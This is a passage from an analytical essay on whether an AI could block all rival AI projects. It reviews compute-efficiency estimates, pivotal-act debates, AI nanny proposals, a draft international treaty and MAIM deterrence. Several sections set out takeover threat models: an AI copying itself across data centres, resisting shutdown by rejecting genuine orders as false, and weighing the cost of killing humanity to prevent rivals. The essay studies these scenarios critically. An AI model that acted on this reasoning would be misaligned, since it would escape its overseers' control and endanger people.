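where C is a model's capability, F is the number of calculations used to train it and b is the quality of the training methods. The constant k is the gain in capability from each unit of ln F, the natural logarithm of F. They estimated k by comparing large and small models that a developer had trained in the same way, and obtained 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To get the same gain from computing power alone, a developer would need exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, times as much. Equivalently, with a year's better methods, a sixth of the computing power is enough.

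Suppose a project needs 100,000 chips today to reach the level the blocking AI is trying to prevent. If that number falls by a factor of g each year, it will be 100,000 / g^t after t years. The 9-fold row uses Ho and colleagues' alternative estimate, which tracks the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable ones.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Chips after 1 year | Chips after 3 years | Chips after 5 years |
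|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 3,700 | 410 |
| 6-fold | 17,000 | 460 | 13 |
| 9-fold | 11,000 | 140 | 2 |

These numbers assume chips of today's type and a training run of the same length. Better chips would reduce them further, and so would a longer run, because a hidden project could use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long. Costs fall even faster than the number of chips because computing power per dollar also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an estimate of 1.3-fold improvement each year. Combined with the 3-fold rate, this would reduce the cost of a billion-dollar training run to about $1.1 million in five years. With the 6-fold rate, it would be about $35,000.

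Surveillance has to improve at the same speed. If inspectors can reliably find any site with at least 1,000 chips, the project in the table drops below that size after about 4.2 years at the 3-fold rate and 2.6 years at the 6-fold rate. Learning to find sites ten times smaller would gain them only another 2.1 and 1.3 years, respectively. A site with 100,000 chips is a large industrial installation, but 13 chips would fit in a cupboard, so finding every project would eventually mean watching what happens in ordinary offices and homes.

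These rates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1-fold, meaning no fall, to 50-fold, at which less than one chip would be enough after five years. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate for only three families of models, all from Meta. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 imply rates of 5-fold and 4-fold. LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold, an estimate Ho and colleagues trust less but had no strong reason to exclude. Without it, the project would need about 30 to 100 chips after five years.

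Two recent models in Epoch's data also suggest that the computation needed to reach a given capability is falling. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Capabilities Index in August 2025, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 after training with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth as many. Two models aren't enough to establish a rate, and Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computation speculative. Some developers also save computation by training their models on the output of stronger ones, which might no longer be possible if a blocking AI kept its output secret.

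Small projects may also benefit less than large ones from better methods. Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve equally at every scale, but they lack the data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that much of the improvement came from innovations that help more as computing power increases. It attributes 88% of the gain it could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing power, to two of them. These are the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, which today's language models use, and a better balance between model size and training data. If future improvements are similar, the number of chips needed would fall more slowly as projects got smaller, and large sites would remain necessary for longer.

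All these rates come from a world in which thousands of people study AI and many publish their results. A blocking AI that closed their laboratories would slow the improvement, and if improvement stopped entirely, the first row of the table would apply. But the AI would then have to suppress research as well as construction. A new training method can begin as an idea in a mathematician's notebook, so this version of the third job requires controlling what people study and tell one another.

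How much an AI must block also depends on its purpose. A project meant to prevent catastrophe must keep others below a fixed level, at which an AI becomes dangerous to the world, and the table applies directly to this aim. An AI whose only goal is to remain the most powerful could let others reach that level as long as it stayed ahead of them. This would require less surveillance at first, but the AI would have to keep making itself more powerful, and other people would eventually have AIs capable of catastrophic harm too.

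### Surviving attempts to switch it off

Companies and states that lose their AI projects will want to stop the AI that blocked them, and its own makers may change their minds about it. If it runs in one large data centre, its opponents will know where to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend such a building against hypersonic missiles. Putting it deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and opponents could sabotage the site during the years it takes to build.

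The AI would be safer from attack if it ran in many places. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that escapes human control, copies itself into scattered data centres, steals money and blackmails people who oppose it. If its makers approved, a blocking AI could spread this way without stealing, because they could supply the data centres. But having more copies, and copies that better resist capture, would also make the AI harder for its makers to turn off.

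The makers could keep a shutdown switch that works on every copy of the AI. Opponents would then try to steal the switch or threaten the people who hold it. If the AI protected the switch from everyone except its makers, it would be guarding the one device that limits it, and it would have to judge whether each shutdown order was genuine. As long as the AI accepts genuine orders, its makers are the singleton, rather than the AI. If it can reject a genuine order by calling it false, it has completed the fourth job against its makers too.

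Even if the AI has only one location, to stop rival projects it must be able to get past other AI companies' defences, including their passwords, monitoring and staff. The company that built it probably relies on much the same defences. Unless that company's security is much better than its rivals', an AI that can break into every rival's data centre can also take control of its own data centre.

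### The argument that no weak AI could do the work

The four jobs suggest that a blocking AI must be dangerous. Yudkowsky argued more generally in 2022 that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act, a single action that stops others from building an AI that destroys the world. He counts an AI as weak if it is passively safe, meaning it lacks the ability to do great damage even if its aims are bad. The argument has five steps.

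1. Other people will soon be able to build a world-destroying AI. Chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so groups with less and less computing power can manage it.
2. A careful project can't remove this danger by holding back, or by building only a harmless AI. Somebody has to stop the others.
3. People can't stop them with the abilities they already have, because the other developers don't want to stop and are roughly as capable.
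4. An AI could therefore solve the problem only by doing things that people could not work out how to do for themselves.
5. An AI that can do such things, against that kind of opposition, is not passively safe.

He concluded: "There are no pivotal weak acts."

Yudkowsky illustrated the power required with the example "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips used to train most AI models. He chose the example because it mildly overestimates what a pivotal act would take, and because it is too drastic for any reader to mistake the plan for a gentle one. He wasn't recommending it. To do it, an AI would have to find nearly every GPU in the world and get past whoever was protecting them. Even that would not finish the third job, since factories could make more chips.

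The gap of a few months between competitors and the falling need for computing power both support the first step, although the rates are uncertain. The weakest inference is from the third step to the fourth. People may fail at a task because it is too hard to work out or because it needs too much labour. They know how to check chip sales and satellite images, but they could never hire enough staff to check every one in the world. An AI might do it without being especially clever. Proposals for an "AI Nanny", an AI of limited power that watches the world for dangerous projects, depend on this possibility. Such an AI would help only with the first job, though. The others would still require governments willing to act on its reports, and according to the third step, that willingness is missing.

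It also matters how long rivals must be stopped. In the passage about weak acts, Yudkowsky asks for something that prevents another AI from destroying the world a year later. Taken literally, any action that delayed every rival by more than a year would meet this requirement. A delay is not enough under his wider argument, because he holds that restraint by the leading developers only postpones the danger unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere. A counterexample to that argument would have to be weak, effective and lasting. A weak act that only delayed rivals would still be valuable, since people could use the time, but it would not result in one AI preventing all others.

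### Many institutions in place of one AI

Critch (2022), an AI researcher, accepts nearly all of this in his reply, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quotes the passage about weak acts, calls it correct, and takes it as a reason why no single company should attempt a pivotal act. He separates the outcome, a world on a safer path, from the act. Many states and companies could each carry out part of the change, in what he calls a pivotal process.

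His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a process if some states and companies designed the devices and others installed them in their own territories.

Critch gives two main reasons to prefer the process. It can happen piece by piece, so no single mistake changes the whole world at once. It also causes less fear. When a company is known to want the power to destroy everyone else's chips, its competitors have a reason to get that power first, and its managers have a reason to worry about employees who are comfortable with that plan.

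Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another reader pointed out that a system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so a clever enough AI could probably hack it. A third asked what would happen if the device was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

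Spreading the work over many institutions changes who does the surveillance and supplies the force, but doesn't reduce how much of either is required. If governments supply the force, as in the earlier example of police who close illegal projects, the AI needs only the first of the four abilities.

Critch's reply leaves open whether the prevention would last. Institutions can continue a job for generations, which a single act can't. But Critch explicitly sets aside whether his example would be enough to make the world safe, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage the coordination. He claims only that a process is safer and more practical to aim for than a single act. This claim is compatible with Yudkowsky's conclusion, because an agreement among many powerful states isn't a weak act by an AI.

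### The few companies that make the chips

Whoever controlled the supply of chips would not need to burn them all. Hendrycks and colleagues note that few companies can make chips capable of running the most advanced models, and that production depends on complex, centralised supply chains in which Taiwan plays a key role. They compare the chips to enriched uranium, whose scarcity lets states limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Sellers could be required to get a licence for every transfer, inspectors could check that chips are where their owners say they are, and the chips could report their location and lock if moved to a forbidden country.

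Cutting off the supply of new chips does not require an AI that is smarter than people. A handful of governments could probably do it with the laws and police they already have. It is therefore the best candidate for an effective measure that is weak in Yudkowsky's sense, and it casts doubt on the third step of his argument. The other developers may be as capable as the careful project, but they are less capable than the states where the chip factories are. Those states have not agreed to act, and an AI could help them agree only by persuading them or by making compliance easier to check.

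Cutting off the supply of new chips would still leave those already sold, and improved methods make each of them more useful every year. To keep a hidden stock's total usefulness from growing, two-thirds of it would have to break down or be seized every year at the 3-fold rate, and five-sixths at the 6-fold rate. A state that felt threatened could also use the time to build its own factories. Control over chip-making would therefore delay rival projects by years, perhaps many, but that control would last only if the same governments also found most of the old chips and restrained the research that makes them more powerful. Inspectors would have more time if small stocks of chips gain less from new methods, as the estimate of scale-dependent progress suggests.

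### Sabotage between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer a different reason to doubt that blocking takes extraordinary power. They think states can already disable each other's AI projects, and that this ability produces a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

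The reasoning is that rivals have a motive to act whether or not the leading state keeps control of its AI. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dictate to everyone else. Rivals could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as bribing insiders to damage a model or causing chips to fail more often. The victim might not notice, because training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong. If sabotage failed, rivals could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each state knows this, so each has a reason not to try to take such a lead.

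Hendrycks and colleagues base their claim that sabotage is relatively easy mainly on the weaknesses of data centres and on a comparison with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They don't cite any case of a state disabling a rival's advanced AI project. The Zero Energy results make the claim more plausible than it was in 2025, although nobody defended that network. If the claim is right, it counts against the fourth step in Yudkowsky's argument, at least for stopping large projects, because states could do the second job without inventing anything.

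But sabotage is easy because the targets are large. A spy can find a building with 100,000 chips and a missile can hit it. The same methods are of little use against 13 chips whose location nobody knows. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence doesn't work on terrorists and other unpredictable actors, and would try to keep advanced AI from them by controlling chips and keeping methods secret. Those measures also get harder as the number of chips needed falls each year.

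*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as temporary. The stalemate "postpones the emergence of superintelligence" but "is not meant to persist for decades". While it lasts, states that want the benefits of better AI have an incentive to accept inspections, which may lead to a more stable arrangement. The paper is therefore arguing that ordinary states can delay superintelligence without a powerful AI. During that delay, several states still have AI projects and can still damage one another's, so no one has blocked all rivals.

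MAIM would also be an obstacle to building such an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack a bid for dominance, and they criticise proposals for a single national superintelligence project for that reason. A project to build an AI that shuts down all the others is the clearest example of such a bid. Its developers would have to hide it from foreign intelligence services or defend it against foreign governments. Either way, the project would need some of the protection described under the fourth job before its AI had stopped any rivals.

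## Proposals for an AI that can stop rivals but do little else

Stopping every rival project takes a great deal of power, but the AI doesn't have to hold all of it. Writers on AI have proposed three approaches. Designers could give the AI the power but limit how it may act. They could leave out most of its intelligence and rely on a government's strength instead. Or they could have human institutions stop rivals and use AI only to help find violations. In each case, the resulting system must still be able to block rivals without being able to cause catastrophic harm.

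### A powerful nanny with built-in limits

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a temporary AI guardian, named after a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He argued that nobody can halt the advance of technology, that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage with it, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He also thought that the guardian would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably leads to a good future, and that it would give people time to work out how to build the superintelligence.

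Goertzel would program the nanny with goals that include:

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of things such as food and housing
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
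- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance
- a mandate to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misinterpreting its goals

These goals keep the AI from improving itself quickly or choosing new aims, but they leave it very powerful. Goertzel puts its intelligence only "somewhat above the human level", which he says might mean as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. In his 2012 journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also allowed for a nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

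Once in place, such an AI could probably block rivals. When asked how it would recognise a new technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. Installing it would be harder. He accepts that either one party would have to do so without asking everybody else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today.

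An AI that controls vehicles, buildings and factories everywhere could kill enormous numbers of people if it had a reason to. Goertzel's limits all work by giving it no such reason. Even the limit on its intelligence works this way, because the AI would be able to improve itself and would only be inhibited from doing so quickly. In the fault tree, these limits are attempts to make the AI's goals safe. They don't contain the AI, because if its goals went wrong, it might lose its inhibitions too.

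The individual limits have gaps too. The inhibition against actions that a strong majority would oppose would rule out killing most of humanity, if the AI predicted people's opinions correctly, but it could allow an action that nearly half of humanity opposed. The mandate to stay open to correction is supposed to catch such mistakes. Goertzel admits that the AI could misinterpret that mandate as well, and calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He offers no remedy if somebody notices a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

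The duty to give up control is no more secure. The nanny must hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than to people, and somebody has to develop that AI while the nanny is preventing dangerous ones. If nobody has found a safe design after 200 years, the nanny must either break its mandate or hand control to an AI that nobody trusts. Goertzel suggests relaunching the nanny for another couple of centuries, but people could do that only if they had regained control first, which the mandate doesn't provide for.

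In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon raised the more general objection that making the nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI, according to the summary in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019). The nanny's makers would have to specify what people want well enough for a mind more intelligent than their own to act on it, and check that the AI really had those goals. They would have to get all this right before giving it control of the world.

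Goertzel had already considered a stronger version of the objection, that a nanny would be harder to build than a safe self-improving AI, and found it implausible. Keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself is very difficult, and the nanny avoids that problem by not rewriting itself. He is right that this makes the task easier, but the other problems remain. His own comparison suggests that people couldn't supervise the nanny, just as a room full of chimpanzees can't supervise a person.

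Goertzel also argued that the lack of rivals would make the nanny safer. Omohundro had warned that AIs would seek resources and power, but Goertzel thought this applied only to AIs competing with others of roughly equal strength. However, the chess-playing AI in Omohundro's example would benefit from more computers even if no other AI existed.

### A government with a narrow AI

In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so somebody must prevent one from being built. He thinks only a powerful AI could do this, but accepts that a superintelligent nanny would bring back the control problem. He therefore proposes a narrow AI, which is good at a limited range of tasks and gets its strength from huge amounts of data rather than from general intelligence.

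Turchin models his "AI police" partly on software that searches large databases for hidden connections between people. New Orleans used such a system, made by Palantir, to pick out potential criminals from their activity on social networks. The AI police would look for people developing forbidden AI in much the same way, with monitoring equipment in every research centre capable of building it.

A program like this can't stop anybody by itself, so Turchin takes the remaining power from a state. He thinks the likeliest places for the project are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Chinese government. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower has money, computers and secret data, and it can learn from published AI research without publishing its own. He puts the NSA's staff at about 40,000 people and its budget at about $10 billion. Such a service also has a nuclear arsenal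 behind it. His plan has four steps:

1. Gain a decisive strategic advantage and know that you have it.
2. Use the advantage to take over the world.
3. Set up a global surveillance system that controls every possible source of global risk, including unauthorised AI research.
4. Ban advanced AI research, or let it advance slowly along some safe path.

The first step includes knowing that one has the advantage, because a country that is far ahead may not realise it. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but in 1947 the Soviet Union made its progress hard to judge by vaguely claiming that the bomb was no longer a secret. Turchin therefore prefers an advantage in gathering information, since it also reveals what opponents can do. The Allied codebreakers of the Second World War probably knew that they were ahead, because an enemy with similar machines would have switched to harder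 codes.

This arrangement seems unlikely to block rivals for long. Turchin thinks any advantage from narrow AI may last no more than a year. Some kinds of advantage would also be useless after a victory. For example, an AI that excelled at nuclear strategy might win a war but could not police research, so the winner would quickly have to invent something that could. He also warns that centralised surveillance often misses the people who run it.

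The plan also depends on narrow AI staying ahead of general AI, as Turchin believed it was in 2018. The models that have since solved the Zero Energy range are general-purpose. A superpower that wanted the strongest tools today would probably use similar models, and the more general they became, the more of the original control problem would return.

Turchin warns that a superpower that overestimated its advantage could start a world war. If it won, it might set up a totalitarian world government that became corrupt and eventually collapsed, and the government's opponents might turn to catastrophic terrorism. Without more advanced AI, this government might fail to foresee new dangers, but developing such AI would create new problems of control. Officials might also run the system for private profit, in what he calls a "mafia-state". He expects real takeovers to pursue nationalist or sectarian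 goals more often than safety.

He calls the plan "dangerous but realistic", but writes that carrying it out could be immoral and that he doesn't recommend it. He would much prefer a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, although he thinks the committee would need AI police too. Yet he ends by suggesting that narrow AI could be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

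Calling the plan realistic seems too generous. Great powers already want to dominate each other and use AI for surveillance, so an attempt is plausible. But the plan works only if the attempt succeeds against other nuclear powers, perhaps within a year.

The narrow AI might well be contained on its own, since a program that searches records for suspicious patterns can't launch a missile. But blocking rivals also requires the officials who use the program and the weapons they command, and together these could kill hundreds of millions of people. The state already has the weapons and the motive comes from its leaders, while the AI makes them more confident that they would win. In Bostrom's terms, the state would be the singleton. Turchin makes the AI less dangerous by leaving the dangerous power with people, who might also use it to seize control for themselves.

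### Is there a level of power that is just right?

Turchin and Goertzel both offer what Turchin, Denkenberger and Green call a global solution. A local solution makes one particular AI safe, which is no protection against a dangerous AI in another laboratory. A global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. Turchin and colleagues sort the global solutions into four groups:

- **No AI:** a ban or some other obstacle prevents anyone from building advanced AI.
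- **One AI:** the first dominant AI prevents the creation of any others.
- **Net of AIs:** many AIs keep each other in balance and together stop any that goes rogue.
- **Humans inside AI:** people become part of the AI or use technology to increase their own abilities.

Both nannies belong under "One AI". Turchin and colleagues divide AI Nannies further by intelligence. The lowest level is a surveillance network that has little intelligence but can enforce a ban. The next is a data-driven AI built by a large international project, followed by a network of narrow AIs acting as police. Goertzel's nanny is the highest level. Turchin's own proposal combines the surveillance network with the AI police.

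They accept that Goertzel's version would be as hard to control as any other strong AI. They write that it might be possible to find a "Goldilocks" path with a weaker system, one strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. Such a path exists only if blocking rivals takes less power than escaping human control. That is unlikely if the AI has to do all four jobs described earlier against people who resist.

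Turchin and colleagues are more hopeful about a nanny AI under international control. They imagine a collection of neural networks too opaque for it to improve itself and too large to leak onto the internet, and they conclude that it would probably be rather safe. These features would make it harder for the AI to grow or escape, but an AI that already ran the world's surveillance and police could cause harm without doing either. The opacity would also make it harder for people to check what it was doing.

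Installing any AI that blocks others could itself cause a catastrophe, even if that AI had perfectly safe goals. Turchin and colleagues note that if an American AI shut down a Chinese one, international law might treat this as an act of war. Even a plan to build such an AI could provoke a nuclear strike. They compare it to the "Doomsday" bomb imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, which could kill all of humanity. Kahn thought building one might be more provocative than a nuclear attack.

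### Leaving the stopping to governments

A treaty could block dangerous projects without a dominant AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until people can make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries join later. The ban would also apply to the two leaders, so no member would have a superintelligence it could use to stop the others. The proposal is closest to "No AI" in Turchin and colleagues' classification, although existing AI would remain in use.

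The agreement would remove the ability to train much stronger models. Its limits depend on the number of calculations in a training run.

| Calculations in a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³ calculations. These limits are strict. By the estimates given earlier, Kimi K2.5 used nearly six times the prohibited number of calculations, and GPT-5 used about 66 times that number.

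Enforcing the limits requires knowing where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), monitored training runs would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. An Executive Council, at first consisting of only those two countries, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent. A technical body under the council would do the monitoring and could pause a training run that alarmed it.

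If somebody broke the rules, member states could respond with trade restrictions, visa bans and frozen assets. They could use targeted cyber or military attacks only in an emergency or after trying everything else. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to bystanders and stop once the forbidden work had stopped.

The draft also restricts research, because limits on chips alone would soon become too weak. A small unmonitored group of chips is not much of a threat at first, since sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. But at the 3-fold yearly rate of improvement discussed earlier, the same chips could match that result in only 54 days after three years of progress. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments could interview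 many of them and protect those who reported violations.

People would do most of the detection in this plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images to look for hidden data centres, and inspecting suspicious sites. It also warns that inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that was underwater or hidden with strong security. AI could help by sorting through the images and through sales records.

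*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more ambitious use, in which two governments could check each other's models without revealing their secrets. An AI that both governments trusted would examine a model and report only whether it met the agreed rules. This would be very useful, but it depends on AI progress that may not happen, since both governments would need good reason to think that the examining AI was competent and that neither side had tampered with it.

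The treaty divides the four jobs very differently from the two nannies.

| Job | Goertzel's nanny | Turchin's narrow nanny | Treaty with AI as detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the projects | The AI | The AI and an intelligence service | Inspectors and intelligence agencies, with help from AI |
| Stop them | The AI | The superpower | Member states, by law, sanctions or force |
| Keep stopping them | The AI, for up to 200 years | The superpower, as long as it stays in control | Member states, through controls on chips and research |
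| Survive being switched off | The AI | The superpower protects the AI | Not needed, because inspections can continue without the AI |

An AI in the detector's role could be contained because it would only produce reports for governments to act on. It wouldn't need robots, weapons or the ability to break into other people's computers, so engineers could leave these out. They could also run it on an isolated computer and switch it off whenever they liked. The argument that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act doesn't count against this arrangement, because governments would stop the rivals.

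The detector would still be contained only if nobody used force on the basis of its reports alone. A faulty detector, or one with bad aims, could report a secret superintelligence project that did not exist. If a government attacked another nuclear power because of that report, the detector would have caused a catastrophe without controlling any weapons. The draft makes this less likely by having the United States and China each verify compliance with their own intelligence services, and by letting members request inspections at short notice. The exception for emergencies is the weak point, since a government that believes it has only hours to act may not wait for an inspector.

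The agreement would do less to contain AI that already exists. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can cause catastrophic harm, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models. Their draft concentrates on training, and they want development to stop before anyone builds such a model. Given the Zero Energy results, an agreement signed now would probably need stronger controls on use than the draft contains. Otherwise the detector might be safe, but anyone who had a more capable model could still use it.

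### What the treaty would cost and whether it could last

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would give up some benefits of better AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections might also reveal secrets, and governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers to oppress people. But Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

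The enforcement powers would be considerable too. Turchin and colleagues thought that an international agency strong enough to enforce an AI ban would amount to a world government for that one purpose. The MIRI draft avoids creating one by leaving the use of force to member states. This keeps power more divided, but the agreement then works only as long as the strongest members want it to.

The Executive Council would have two members and decide unanimously, so if China or the United States accused the other of running a secret project, the accused country could presumably block a finding against itself. The accuser would then have to accept the violation, leave the agreement or act on its own. A country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it can't go on to build superintelligence, but a government determined to build it would have little reason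 to wait.

Countries that never join an agreement are another danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere.

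The history of nuclear weapons gives this argument some support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and most experts credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues believe a single failure to stop superintelligence could be fatal. Their agreement would therefore have to work better than the treaty they modelled it on.

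The members would also have little time to react. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using today's AI, a government could break the agreement and quickly start a large training run. If the members destroyed the chips and closed the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues doubt that governments would accept such a plan. A sudden discovery could shorten the warning further. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A new approach that needed few chips could make much of the monitoring useless.

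Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but wrote that the political will did not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with domestic tracking of chips and promises not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They expect that even after adoption, leaders might suspect a secret project they could not find, and would then have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build their own superintelligence.

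## How the absence of rivals changes motives and checks

Engineers can't easily build an AI that stops rival projects by itself without also giving it the capacity for mass harm. People's safety then depends on what the AI has reason to do and on who could still stop or punish it, and both change once the rivals are gone.

An AI's final goals need not change once it has no rivals. Bostrom compares the orthogonality thesis with the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. An AI that learns it has no competitors gains a new belief, which affects only how it pursues its existing goals. Some harmful actions that made sense in a race would now be pointless, while others might become less risky for the AI.

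### People as the source of new rivals

An AI that has stopped every rival project still shares the world with the species that started them. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that this would give even an AI that was completely indifferent to people a reason to kill them. Soares later wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. MIRI's *The Problem*, from the same year, makes the same argument and adds that an AI with an easy way to eliminate all rivals for good would probably take it. The reasoning has four steps:

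1. An AI can achieve almost any goal more reliably if it stays in control, so it has a reason to stay in control.
2. People who built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the new one might take that control away.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to make sure that people can't build another.
4. Killing them is the easiest reliable way to do that.

The first three steps are hardly in doubt for an AI that blocks rivals, since it already prevents new projects. The fourth is much weaker. Soares thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than protecting all its infrastructure from whatever they might build next, or watching them closely enough to catch every attempt. But an AI in the plain case already has that surveillance, because it could not have blocked its rivals without it. It could also close the chip factories, which Scher and colleagues think might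 take a decade or more to rebuild, and take away the existing chips, so that even skilled engineers couldn't train a model.

The AI could stop people from building rivals without killing them, although many might die anyway. Hospitals, power grids and food deliveries depend on computers, so an AI that seized the world's chips without caring about the consequences could cause mass death without intending to. It might also kill only the people with the skills to build a rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such researchers, so killing them all would fall far short of the ten million deaths in Sotala's definition of a catastrophe. But others could learn the same skills, so an AI that wanted to be certain no rival would ever be built would have some reason to kill more people.

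### The cost of leaving people alive

In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI would give up very little by leaving people alive. He guessed that it could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to protect itself from humanity, and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies.

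A simple inequality shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that guarding people costs the AI a share m of its resources and leaves a chance p that they build a rival that takes everything. Suppose that trying to kill them carries a chance q of going wrong and costing the AI everything. Finally, let v be the value the AI places on people staying alive, as a share of its resources. When all four numbers are small, killing serves the AI's goals better only if

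m + p > q + v.

With Christiano's figures, the left side is at most about a billionth. Even if the attack could not fail, an AI that valued humanity at a hundred-millionth of its resources would do better to leave people alone. But a weaker AI might face a 1% chance that people build a successful rival. It would then have reason to spare people only if it valued them at more than 1% of its resources or if attacking them carried a substantial risk. The motive to kill for security is therefore strongest in an AI that has only just blocked its rivals and could easily lose its position.

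An AI with no deadline may also care about the distant future, and small risks add up over time. If people under guard had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of secretly building a successful rival, the chance over 10,000 years would be about 63%. This supports Soares's argument, but only if the yearly chance stays the same. That chance should fall as the AI grows stronger and its lead over any hidden project widens. If it halved every year, the total would never exceed about 1 in 5,000. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, argues that an established singleton would always be stable because it would have the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent. If he is right, p is very small and the AI gains little security by killing anyone.

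The remaining question is whether v is also close to zero. Christiano thinks an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, since people spend far more than a trillionth of what they have on preserving the environment and treating fictional characters well. Soares thinks getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but such an AI might replace living people with an improved imitation, which he would count as killing them.

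Published estimates of how deadly an AI takeover would be vary widely. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. Another commenter first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered this to about 20% and gave a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. These are personal guesses, and they cover takeovers in general, including those in which several AIs fight one another.

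### What changes when nobody is racing

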